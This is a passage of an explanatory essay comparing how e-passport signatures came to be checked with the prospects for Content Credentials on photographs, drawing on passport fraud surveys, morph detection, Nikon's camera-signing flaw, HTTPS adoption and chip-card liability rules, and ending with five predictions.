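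| Real photograph with a small AI edit | That an AI tool changed the file | Yes | Viewers take the whole picture for AI-made |

If the signed statement is false, the signer can improve its own procedures or withdraw the signature. If the statement is true but someone uses it to deceive, only the checker can catch it, by comparing the signed content with something the signature does not cover, such as the face of the traveller at the desk.

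### Fraud at the passport office

The 2011 Frontex study predicted that as better chips made passports harder to forge, people would instead try to obtain genuine ones dishonestly or use genuine ones belonging to somebody who looked like them. It also predicted that improved biometric checks would then make lookalikes easier to catch, leaving the passport office as the main target for fraud.

The questionnaire gives some support for this order. When asked whether fraudulently issued passports would lead to unauthorised entry, 9 respondents answered very likely, 18 likely and 8 not likely, so 77 percent of those who gave a rating considered it likely or very likely. For lookalikes, the counts were 8, 12 and 17, so 54 percent considered it likely or very likely. These figures reflect officials' opinions and do not measure fraud.

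Fifteen years later, the agency still expected much the same. According to the travel site VisasNews, Frontex's *Risk Analysis for 2026/2027* (2026) predicts that some smuggling networks will respond to the EU's new Entry/Exit System with fake documents, fraudulently obtained documents and genuine documents used by impostors. The inclusion of fake documents suggests that forgery has not disappeared.

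A passport office has to decide who an applicant is before the state signs anything, and in 2011 European offices did this in different ways. About 80 percent of the Frontex respondents said their office used a trusted government source, such as a register of citizens, while the other 20 percent relied only on documents the applicant supplied. Thirty percent said one official regularly issued passports without a colleague's involvement, and 40 percent said their country did not regularly audit every part of the process.

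The experts at the Warsaw workshop gave their highest rating for application risks, 15 out of 25, to officials' lack of formal training in judging birth certificates and similar documents. They suggested replacing these documents with central databases where possible, requiring two or three officials to approve each passport, and auditing closely wherever one official still worked alone. They were also concerned about people who often lose passports, since a lost passport may have gone to a lookalike. States are usually obliged to issue passports to their citizens, so the experts proposed shorter validity or higher fees for these applicants instead of refusal.

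None of these measures involves the chip. In some countries, data protection law also limits them by requiring the passport office to delete parts of earlier applications. The office then has to treat many returning applicants as first-time applicants, with no old photograph to compare with the new one.

### Lookalikes

The signature vouches for the photograph, but an officer or a gate still has to compare it with the traveller.

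People are not very good at matching a face to a photograph. In an experiment published in 2014, the psychologist David White and colleagues asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14 percent of the photographs that showed somebody else. They did no better than students on a similar task, and long experience did not help, though some individuals were very accurate. The researchers suggested choosing staff for their ability to match faces. Border officers can also ask questions and look for nervousness, so 14 percent is not an estimate of how many impostors get through.

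In the Frontex survey, 40 percent of respondents in one part of the questionnaire, and 60 percent in another, thought a sharper photograph on the chip might help. Most saw fingerprint checks as a major solution, because a lookalike's fingerprints do not match. EU passports have carried fingerprints since 2009, but respondents from all but one state said that first-line officers did not check them, and the two respondents from the remaining state disagreed with each other. Respondents mentioned obstacles such as slow checks, poor-quality prints, the association with criminal investigations and the cost of the extra certificates that a border agency needs to read fingerprints from another state's passport.

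The Entry/Exit System partly solves this problem for visitors from outside the EU by keeping its own record of their faces and, for those who do not need a visa, their fingerprints. If two people use one passport on different trips, the second person's fingerprints should not match the first person's record. The system doesn't register EU citizens, so it offers no such protection for EU passports.

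### Photographs blended from two faces

A morph is a photograph blended from two people's faces. Face recognition software may match it to both, so two people could use one passport, according to guidelines for passport offices and border agencies from NIST (2025), the US standards institute. One of them can commit fraud at the passport office by submitting the morph with genuine papers under their own name. The state then signs a photograph that also resembles the other person, who could pose as the first at the border.

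Experts at the 2011 workshop generally gave morphing a low rating, although a speaker in another session had shown them border incidents involving it. This surprised the Frontex researchers, who suggested that the experts saw little risk because borders then hardly used the biometric data on chips.

The best remedy is to control how the photograph is taken. NIST says that trusted capture, in which the authority knows where the picture came from, can reduce the threat significantly. In the 2011 survey, only 15 percent of respondents said the passport office always took the photograph, while 40 percent said applicants always had to bring their own.

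Where applicants still supply photographs, software can look for signs of blending, but its accuracy depends heavily on whether it was trained on that kind of morph. Fordham's *NIST releases article to combat face morph detection* reports that detectors given a single image can catch up to 100 percent of morphs while wrongly flagging 1 percent of genuine photographs. The share they catch can drop to 40 percent when the morphs come from unfamiliar software. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that by May 2026 a detector could catch roughly 72 percent at the same rate of false alarms.

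Suppose a state receives five million applications a year and one photograph in 10,000 is a morph. A detector that catches 72 percent of morphs and flags 1 percent of genuine photographs would catch 360 of the 500 morphs. It would also flag about 50,000 honest applicants, or 200 every working day, so staff would have to investigate about 139 honest people for each morph they found. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, a continuing test of detection software, ranks products at a stricter setting that flags only 0.3 percent of genuine photographs. That would reduce the false alarms to 15,000 a year but let more morphs through.

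Mei Ngan of NIST suggested running detectors "behind the scenes" and investigating flagged cases afterwards, Biometric Update reports. This avoids delaying applicants, but the state may already have signed a blended photograph by the time someone investigates. Ngan also described searching a whole photograph database when someone renews a passport. A genuine photograph should match one person strongly, so strong matches with several people may indicate a morph. The search can expose the second person only if the database also contains their photograph.

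Checking a second biometric at the border, such as fingerprints, can catch what a face comparison misses, because a blended photograph doesn't make the second person's fingerprints match. Ngan gave Singapore's Changi Airport as an example of combining several biometrics.

### The Nikon Z6 III

The clearest case of false content with a genuine camera signature comes from Nikon. On 27 August 2025 the company released an update that let the Z6 III sign photographs with Content Credentials. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and at creators whose work had to be highly trustworthy. It called the function a beta version, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025).

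Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that a Z6 III could sign a photograph from a camera that had no signing certificate. He later got his own Z6 III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The camera used its own key, which nobody had stolen, and a certificate that Nikon had issued. Checking tools accepted the result.

Nikon confirmed a technical issue on 4 September and announced the next day that it had suspended the service. The announcement did not describe the issue, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). About two weeks later, Nikon emailed registered users to say that it would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension. The email, quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), said that the credentials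 on pictures those users had already signed were no longer valid and "cannot be used as proof of provenance".

Honest photographers therefore lost their proof too. Time-stamps can preserve proof for pictures signed before a key was stolen, but they could not help because the flaw had been there from the start. The photographers also could not retake the same pictures with a corrected camera.

The suspension also left cameras able to sign pictures if they never connected to Nikon's online service. It stopped users from installing new certificates, but a camera deleted its existing certificate only when it next connected. Checkers therefore had to reject the certificates, and by default the available checking tools did not look for revocations. Horshack's pictures failed when he turned that check on in one tool and passed when he kept the default setting. heise's *Photo news* likewise found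 that other checking sites still accepted the false pictures.

Horshack asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source checking program, to make the revocation check the default. He told PetaPixel that Nikon had done everything it could to address the flaw. That is fair as a judgement of how Nikon handled the certificates, since it revoked all of them within about a month of the launch. But Nikon could not change how other people's software treated the revoked certificates.

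The service was still disabled on 25 August 2026, almost a year after the suspension, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). In October Nikon released another Z6 III update that fixed several exposure and autofocus faults, but the list of changes in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) does not mention the signing service.

### A true signature on a picture of a screen

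A flawless camera can still sign a misleading photograph. If somebody photographs a screen showing an AI-generated scene, the signature correctly records that the camera took the photograph at that moment. A viewer who can't tell that the photograph shows a screen may think the camera was at the scene.

According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, its supported cameras record information when they take a picture that helps show whether the subject was three-dimensional or a flat image on a screen. As of December 2026, the service covers still photographs but not video. Photographers pay $24.99 a year for the signing licence and can then upload a picture to get a "Camera Verify" report with its own web address. They can choose most of what the report discloses, so they can give evidence of how they took a picture without publishing the original.

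The web address is useful on social media because a link in a post survives when the platform strips the manifest from the picture. Viewers still have to click the link and check that the report describes the picture they are looking at.

The depth check tests only whether the subject is three-dimensional. Some honest photographs have flat subjects, such as a painting or a leaked document, so a failed check does not prove deception. A staged scene with real actors is three-dimensional and should pass. Sony says that the report verifies how a photo was created but not whether what it is claimed to show is true. A photographer who wants to prove that claim needs other evidence, such as witnesses or pictures that other people took at the same place.

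### Real photographs that look AI-made

Signed information can also make a real picture look fake. Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a protest and uses an AI tool to remove a speck of dust from the sky. The editing program correctly records that an AI tool changed the picture. If a platform reduces this record to the label "AI-generated", viewers may conclude that the protest never happened. Both the record and the label are roughly true, but the label helps anyone who wants to deny the protest.

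Young and colleagues at Microsoft use the term "reversal" attacks for deliberate attempts to make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. These attacks exploit how people understand a label as much as any technical weakness, so stronger signatures alone would not stop them.

Their main remedy is to show more detail. Checking sites could mark the edited part of a picture and, where possible, display small copies of the images that went into it. In the protest example, a viewer would see a tiny marked spot in the sky and an untouched crowd. They also want regulators that require visible AI marks to support one standard design that people everywhere would interpret the same way. They consider attacks on these marks inevitable.

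A more detailed label requires more of the viewer's attention, and most people see a picture for a few seconds while scrolling. A label that distinguished "edited with AI" from "made with AI" would take no longer to read than the existing ones, but it could not show whether the edit mattered. Removing a speck of dust and removing a person from the crowd would both count as editing.

### After a bad signature

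When somebody discovers that a genuine signature protects false content, the mathematics of the signature does not change. Any remedy has to reach checkers by another route:

| Remedy | What it affects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Flag a passport's number | That passport only | Checkers that do not consult the database |
| Revoke a state's document signer certificate | Every passport signed with that key, genuine ones included | Border agencies with an old revocation list |
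| Revoke a camera's certificate | Every picture signed with it, honest ones included | Checking tools that ignore revocations |
| Correct a platform's label | Later views of the post on that platform | People who have already seen it, and copies elsewhere |

For a single fraudulent passport, flagging the number is much better than revoking the certificate, because revocation could cause tens of thousands of honest travellers to fail the check. The state cancels the passport and shares its number through police databases, such as Interpol's database of stolen and lost travel documents. An officer who searches the database then sees a warning even though the chip passes the check.

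European offices told Frontex that they cancel passports by cutting the machine-readable lines or punching holes in the booklet, which commonly does not disable the chip for good. Thirty-five percent of respondents also described exceptions in which the old passport stayed valid, for example because it contained a current visa. A person who looks at the booklet will notice a hole, but a phone app that reads only the chip cannot detect it, and the company behind the app may have no access to police databases.

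Flagging also depends on border officers checking for the flags. Workshop participants heard that at least one EU country delivered passports by ordinary mail and, to compensate, checked every arriving traveller against Interpol's database. Most other countries at the external border did not check everyone, so a passport stolen from the post in that country might still have worked elsewhere. A lookalike who has bought a passport from its owner is even less likely to be caught this way, unless the owner later reports it lost.

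A signed picture has no equivalent of the passport number. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI-made picture of a flood because a camera with a flaw like Nikon's has signed it. When the newspaper finds out, it can print a correction, and platforms can relabel the posts they host. But anyone who saved the file still has a copy with a valid signature. The camera maker can revoke the certificate, as Nikon did, but this doesn't help viewers whose software doesn't check for revocations. Young and colleagues therefore recommend regularly updating the lists of trusted signers that checking sites use, to reflect how signers have dealt with security incidents.

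A report stored online, like Sony's, would be easier to correct, because everybody who follows the link sees the same page. In principle, the operator could withdraw the report for one picture without affecting other photographers' reports. Viewers would then depend on the operator to keep the page online and judge complaints fairly.

A photographer needs the platform's help to correct a wrong AI label on a real photograph, because the label can be wrong even if the photographer's signature is valid. A photographer who has the original manifest, with the edited area marked, has a strong case. If the platform has deleted the manifest from its copy and the photographer has not kept the original file, the platform has only the photographer's word.

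## How far the passport case predicts the media case

States signed passports for years before most border agencies could fully check them. Anyone who expects the same of Content Credentials is relying on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Signing spread because the rules obliged governments to sign.
2. Checking lagged because border agencies lacked keys, had other ways to check travellers and gained little from verifying the chip.
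3. Signed media has the same structure.
4. Therefore signing will outrun checking for years.

The argument is an inference from the two histories, not a published forecast. Paquin, a Microsoft engineer who works on the C2PA standard, more modestly compares Content Credentials to a clothing label, which shows where a garment came from but which somebody can remove, leave out or fake. Travellers, by contrast, can't choose to go without a passport.

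### Testing the premises

Obligation best explains why some states adopted e-passports early. American law pushed Visa Waiver countries to put chips in their passports, and EU law required most member states to do the same from August 2006. These overlapping groups had at most 62 members between them in 2010, yet more than 160 states issued e-passports by July 2025. So about 100 states signed their passports without either duty, perhaps to make travel easier for their citizens. But each had a passport authority that could, with one decision, make signing universal as old booklets expired.

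Media has no such authority, and C2PA (2025) designed its standard for voluntary adoption. IPTC found manifests in only 0.22 percent of the web images it sampled. Signing can get ahead of checking only where signing has spread, which so far means mainly the output of large AI companies. The signing and checking of ordinary photographs have barely begun.

Of the three causes of slow checking, weak incentives look like the main one, with missing keys making matters worse. CBP had access to the key directory and new readers by early 2011 but took another eleven years to trace keys. Many European agencies lacked the certificates. Companies that verify passports by phone also lacked them but sought them out, because accepting a false passport can cost them or their clients money.

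Whether signed media has the same structure depends on which features count:

| Feature | Passports | Signed media | Expect checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split responsibility | One state signs, another state's border agency checks | A company signs, a platform or viewer checks | Later |
| Keys | Incomplete collections | One public list, which omits some signers | A little sooner |
| Unsigned items | Accepted until the old passports expired | Accepted indefinitely | Later |
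| Equipment | Readers in thousands of lanes | A software update | Sooner |
| Who has to act | A border agency in every state | A few platforms and browser makers | Sooner |
| Time pressure | A queue | None for the software | Sooner |
| Life of the signed item | Up to ten years | No limit | Later, for old files |
| Who sees the result | A trained officer | Anybody | Later |

Web software can change quickly. In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, Google gave website operators 102 days' notice that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities whose keys use ECDSA P-256, a common method. From 15 March 2027, visitors to a site that still depends on such a key will see a full-page warning. Passports change far more slowly because old booklets stay in use for up to ten years.

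A fast update helps only if somebody wants to make it, though. Once CBP had its new readers, it still needed software and certificate files. Where officers already read the chip, tracing the key would have added a fraction of a second per traveller. The media case has software updates and no queue, but these remove obstacles that were not what held CBP back. They matter more in comparison with British ports, where officers did skip chips to shorten queues.

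Passports needed action from every government, whereas a handful of companies could put credentials in front of most viewers. Relying on so few companies can also slow adoption, because they can remove the credentials. All eight platforms in The Washington Post's test did so.

Age is a harder problem for media than for passports. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes a signed image from a pilot project run by Arizona's Secretary of State. The image passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Expired certificates are part of the reason such files fail. American law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months, so a picture that stops verifying after twelve months is of little use as an election record. Chrome can make website operators replace their certificates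 because they are still running their sites and don't want to lose visitors. Most old photographs have no one who still maintains them and has a similar incentive.

### How websites came to use certificates

HTTPS is the secure form of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. The website presents a certificate, and the browser traces it to an authority it already trusts, much as a border system traces a passport's signature. Browsers and servers had begun to support HTTPS by 1996. *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) reports that all major browsers had long supported it, while many websites still did not. In August 2017, over 60 percent of the 10,000 most popular sites supported HTTPS, but only 45 percent of the rest of the top million did.

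The web therefore had checkers without enough signatures, whereas passports had signatures without enough checkers. Over the following decade, Chrome raised the pressure on sites in steps:

| Date | Share of Chrome browsing over HTTPS | How Chrome treated insecure pages |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 30–45% | No general warning |
| Early 2017 | More than half on desktop computers | Warned on pages that asked for passwords or card numbers |
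| July 2018 | Over 76% on Android phones | Began marking every insecure page "Not secure" |
| About 2020 | 95–99% | Kept the same label |
| October 2026 | Little changed since 2020, on 2025 figures | Began asking permission before opening an insecure public site |

Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) give the HTTPS shares for 2015 and 2020 in *HTTPS by default*, and Zeman (2018) reports Google's figure for July 2018 in *Google Now Highlighting Insecure Web Sites*. The measures differ slightly, but the warnings clearly followed the growth in HTTPS. Felt, Barnes and colleagues, in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, found that HTTPS's share of desktop browsing rose by more than ten percentage points in 2016, before browsers warned users about passwords on insecure pages. The number of leading sites that used HTTPS by default doubled in the year to early 2017.

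Other things were changing in those years. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, gave certificates away and had more than 20 million in use by January 2017. Google ranked secure sites slightly higher in its search results, and the White House told federal agencies to use HTTPS on their sites. Mirian and colleagues studied a million sites and found that a site's age and server software did little to predict whether it used HTTPS. Cost was a better predictor, as was whether the hosting company turned HTTPS on automatically and for free. They blamed the slow uptake on HTTPS being "an option, not a default". Their data show only a correlation, and hosting companies that offer free certificates may attract unusual customers, but the explanation fits the timing.

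The warnings probably helped to complete the move to HTTPS. In February 2018, when Google's *A secure web is here to stay* announced the label that would appear in July, HTTPS carried over 68 percent of Chrome's traffic on Android. By the time the label appeared, the figure was over 76 percent. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, and site owners had a hint of the label before February. Helme, who writes about web security, traces it to a plan that Google published in September 2016.

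Chrome's label was also a weak signal to users. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains that people can overlook passive warnings, and that the label appeared only after the insecure connection had exposed the user. Google took eight years to move from the label to a prompt that users have to answer. LinkedIn's pin and YouTube's note in the expanded description are also passive labels, and they are easier to miss than a warning in the address bar.

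Chrome could introduce the prompt because insecure sites had become rare. Thompson and colleagues first tried it on a small percentage of users, and the median user saw fewer than one warning a week. Going by IPTC's sample, if a platform put a similar prompt in front of every unsigned picture, users would have to answer it for about 998 pictures in every 1,000, and they would learn to dismiss it within minutes.

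Websites adopted HTTPS when certificates became free and automatic and a few browser makers could put pressure on the remaining sites. Signing media is also becoming easier, since some phones and AI generators do it without the user's help. But every browser already checked certificates when Let's Encrypt opened, whereas no major browser shows Content Credentials by default. The web's history is therefore encouraging for signing but a much weaker guide to whether checking will spread.

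### How payment cards moved to chips

The decisive change for payment cards was in who paid for fraud. American cards used to rely on a magnetic strip, which a thief could copy onto another card. A chip card produces a different cryptographic message for every transaction, so a copied message can't be used for the next one. Chip authentication protects passports on the same principle. Chip cards helped only if the bank issued them and the shop bought a terminal that could read them.

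In August 2011, Visa announced that it would speed up the move to chips in the United States (Visa, 2011). At the time, the bank that issued a card bore the full cost of counterfeit fraud in shops, as Visa later acknowledged, so a shopkeeper who bought a new terminal would mostly have been saving the bank's money. From 1 October 2015, Visa changed the rule so that whoever prevented a chip transaction would pay for the resulting counterfeit fraud. Visa's notice *U.S. Automated Fuel Dispenser EMV Liability Shift Delayed* sets out the two main cases. If the terminal could read chips but the card had none, the issuing bank paid. If a criminal used a counterfeit of a chip card at a terminal that could not read chips, the shop's bank paid and could pass the loss on to the shop.

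According to Visa (2019), 392,000 merchant locations accepted chip cards in September 2015, just before the new rule took effect. By June 2019, more than 3.7 million did, or 80 percent of American storefronts. If the number of storefronts stayed about the same, only about one in twelve accepted chips in September 2015. Few merchants switched during the four years' notice they were given, but most had switched within four years after the rule took effect.

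Visa reported that counterfeit fraud fell by 62 percent across all merchants between September 2015 and March 2019, and by 87 percent at merchants that had completed the chip upgrade. The 62 percent is the fairer figure, because Visa had promoted the upgrade and chose the comparison, and the merchants that upgraded fully may also have differed from the rest. Independent data from the Federal Reserve (2018) also show a decline, over a shorter period. Losses to counterfeit cards fell from $3 billion in 2015 to $2.6 billion in 2016, while chips' share of the value of in-person card payments rose from 3.2 percent to 26.4 percent.

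Total card fraud still rose, from $7.1 billion to $7.5 billion, because fraud in remote payments, such as online purchases, rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. A chip does not protect a payment if the buyer only types in the card number. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* reports that in-person fraud fell as remote fraud rose. It does not show that the same criminals switched from one to the other, and growth in online shopping could account for part of the rise.

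Petrol stations provide something close to a controlled comparison, because they faced the same cards and the same threat of liability as other merchants, but upgrading a pump cost much more than replacing a counter terminal. Card networks first gave them until October 2017 and then until April 2021. American Banker's *EMV deadline nears for gas stations, but many won't make it* explains that the cost of new pumps did not always outweigh the likely fraud losses. In a survey some months before the final deadline, 31 percent of station operators had no chip acceptance at their outdoor pumps. Payments Dive reported another survey, of merchants with about 45,000 stations, in which only about 48 percent expected to have chip readers on every pump in time.

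Merchants responded to the size of the loss compared with the cost of avoiding it, as the formula for border agencies would predict. Visa could shift the loss because banks and merchants accept its rules as a condition of taking cards. A platform has no such contract with a viewer who believes a fake video, and the damage is harder to value than a fraudulent purchase. Legislators can attach penalties to platforms' duties, as California has done, but a fine for failing to display a label does not make the platform pay for the damage the deception causes. An insurer or a marketplace is closer to Visa's position because it can set its own terms for the photographs it accepts.

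### The published cases for and against Content Credentials

The Content Authenticity Initiative makes the most confident published case in its review at the start of 2026, calling the trajectory "unmistakable". It argues that an open standard takes longer to build than one company's product, but that only an open one can work across the whole media industry, and that the slow part is over. It points to cameras and phones that sign pictures as people take them, editing programs that carry the record forward, and a conformance programme that makes products behave consistently. The initiative sees the start of a shift from products that support credentials to people who rely on them. It welcomes the new laws as a stimulus but thinks demand for trustworthy media predates them.

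Young and colleagues add an argument that does not depend on the initiative's optimism. They expect most media to become a mixture of real and synthetic, with synthetic material eventually outweighing the authentic kind. Attention should then shift from detecting fakes to what they call "certifying reality itself". On this view, credentials could succeed even if deceivers never sign anything, because a news agency or a court would value proof that a picture is genuine. This argument is stronger because a signature becomes informative long before its absence does. It still leaves open who will check the credentials, and the initiative's evidence is mostly about products that sign. The initiative concedes in its review that viewers are coming to understand credentials only gradually.

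Golaszewski and colleagues, who include researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and the US National Security Agency, make the strongest technical case against relying on credentials now. They analysed the specification with formal methods, which prove mathematically what a design does and does not guarantee, and then tested real products. They say the standard is meant to ensure that checkers detect tampering with the credentials and with the protected parts of the file. They argue that a trustworthy system would also ensure that the signing device and the checker agree on the time-stamp, that conforming checkers agree with one another, and that checkers detect a change anywhere in the file. They conclude that the standard achieves none of these five goals.

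Several of their findings bear directly on the passport comparison:

- Conforming checkers do not have to look for revoked certificates. Months after Nikon revoked the certificate behind an AI-generated picture that Adam Horshack's camera had signed, one conforming checker called the signature valid and another called it invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation.
- The standard lets a signer leave some of a file's metadata unprotected, so that people can remove sensitive details later. The researchers changed the location recorded in a photograph from a Pixel 10 Pro, and a conforming checker displayed the false one.
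- Somebody can replace a time-stamp without breaking the signature. This weakens the check that would otherwise expose an old flood picture with a new caption.
- The conformance programme sets no security requirements for checkers and relies largely on what companies report about their own products.

The last of these contradicts the initiative's claim about the conformance programme, and test results should count for more than an assurance. Border agencies had a similar problem when faulty passports set off false alarms, which gave officers a reason to ignore the system. A newsroom that gets opposite answers from two approved checkers will probably ignore them too.

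The researchers say the standard could still become a widely used tool if C2PA fixes these faults. For now, they call it a promising idea that nobody should rely on for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence, and warn that adopting it too early could make misinformation worse. The Pixel 10 Pro and the January 2026 version of the standard include some of their suggestions, but the April version addressed none of their concerns.

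Kaye and Dixon object on different grounds. They think adoption is already accelerating, and they worry about its effects. C2PA accepts in its own analysis of possible harms that the system could make people lose control over their personal information and help others suppress speech. Products may also override the standard's privacy guidance. If Kaye and Dixon are right, wide adoption would not be enough to make Content Credentials a success.

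*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* takes a middle position that fits the current evidence well. It treats a manifest as evidence "when present and silent when absent", and recommends using it alongside watermarks, logs and contractual warranties. A company could follow that advice without waiting for others to sign or check manifests.

### Five predictions

If incentives explain the passport record, that record should help to predict where people will check signed media first. These predictions run to the end of 2029 unless they give another date:

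| Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Routine checking will come first where software makes the decision or the checker bears the loss | Major browsers check every signed picture by default before insurers, banks or marketplaces commonly require signed photographs |
| Some large platforms will still miss many signed AI files in 2028 | An independent audit that year finds that Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube each label at least 90 percent of them |
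| Platforms will display manifests before they reliably trace the signers | An audit with harmless test files from unlisted signers finds that most platforms withhold the signer's claims or mark them as unverified |
| No large general platform will penalise all unsigned photographs | One warns about them or ranks them lower for all users |
| Deceivers will mostly avoid signatures or misuse genuine ones instead of forging them | Fact-checkers' records for a full year show more fakes with forged or altered manifests than with no manifest at all |

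The evidence so far mostly supports the prediction that software and parties with money at stake will check provenance before ordinary viewers do. Platforms already scan uploads for manifests, while viewers need a browser extension or a separate website to check them. The evidence about parties that bear the loss still comes mostly from passports, and nobody has published a count of insurers that require signed photographs. The strongest evidence against the prediction is Apple's reference images, which let ordinary viewers check a picture, but few phones can make them.

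The prediction that platforms will still miss signed files in 2028 is the one most likely to fail. LinkedIn already caught every signed file in Indicator's March audit, and California's duty on large platforms begins on 1 January 2027. But Instagram appeared not to read manifests, and the web's move to secure connections suggests that the last few holdouts can take years to switch. Thompson and colleagues found that many of the companies still using insecure connections had not given the change attention, though it would not have been especially hard.

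Whether platforms trace signers is still unknown. They may well not, because companies can often satisfy a duty to display information without verifying it, just as CBP showed officers the data on passport chips without verifying it. Young and colleagues fear that California's wording will lead platforms to show viewers ordinary metadata, which anyone can edit. Researchers could easily test this by posting an image signed by an invented company and checking what platforms tell viewers.

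Too few photographs are currently signed to justify penalising unsigned ones. Chrome waited until well over 90 percent of browsing was secure before it made users respond to a warning, and signed photographs are nowhere near that share. A smaller service could reasonably act sooner if it controls how its pictures are made. So an insurer that rejects pictures from outside its own app, or a news agency that accepts only signed work from its staff, would not refute the prediction.

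The card figures give some support to the idea that deceivers will bypass signatures, since remote fraud grew while counterfeiting fell. Bypassing them is easier in media, because unsigned files are normal. In the known case of false pictures with genuine camera signatures, a photographer publicly demonstrated the Nikon flaw. That does not show what deceivers do in private, and no published count sorts fakes by the state of their manifests. If fact-checkers recorded this, they would also learn how often a signature had helped them.
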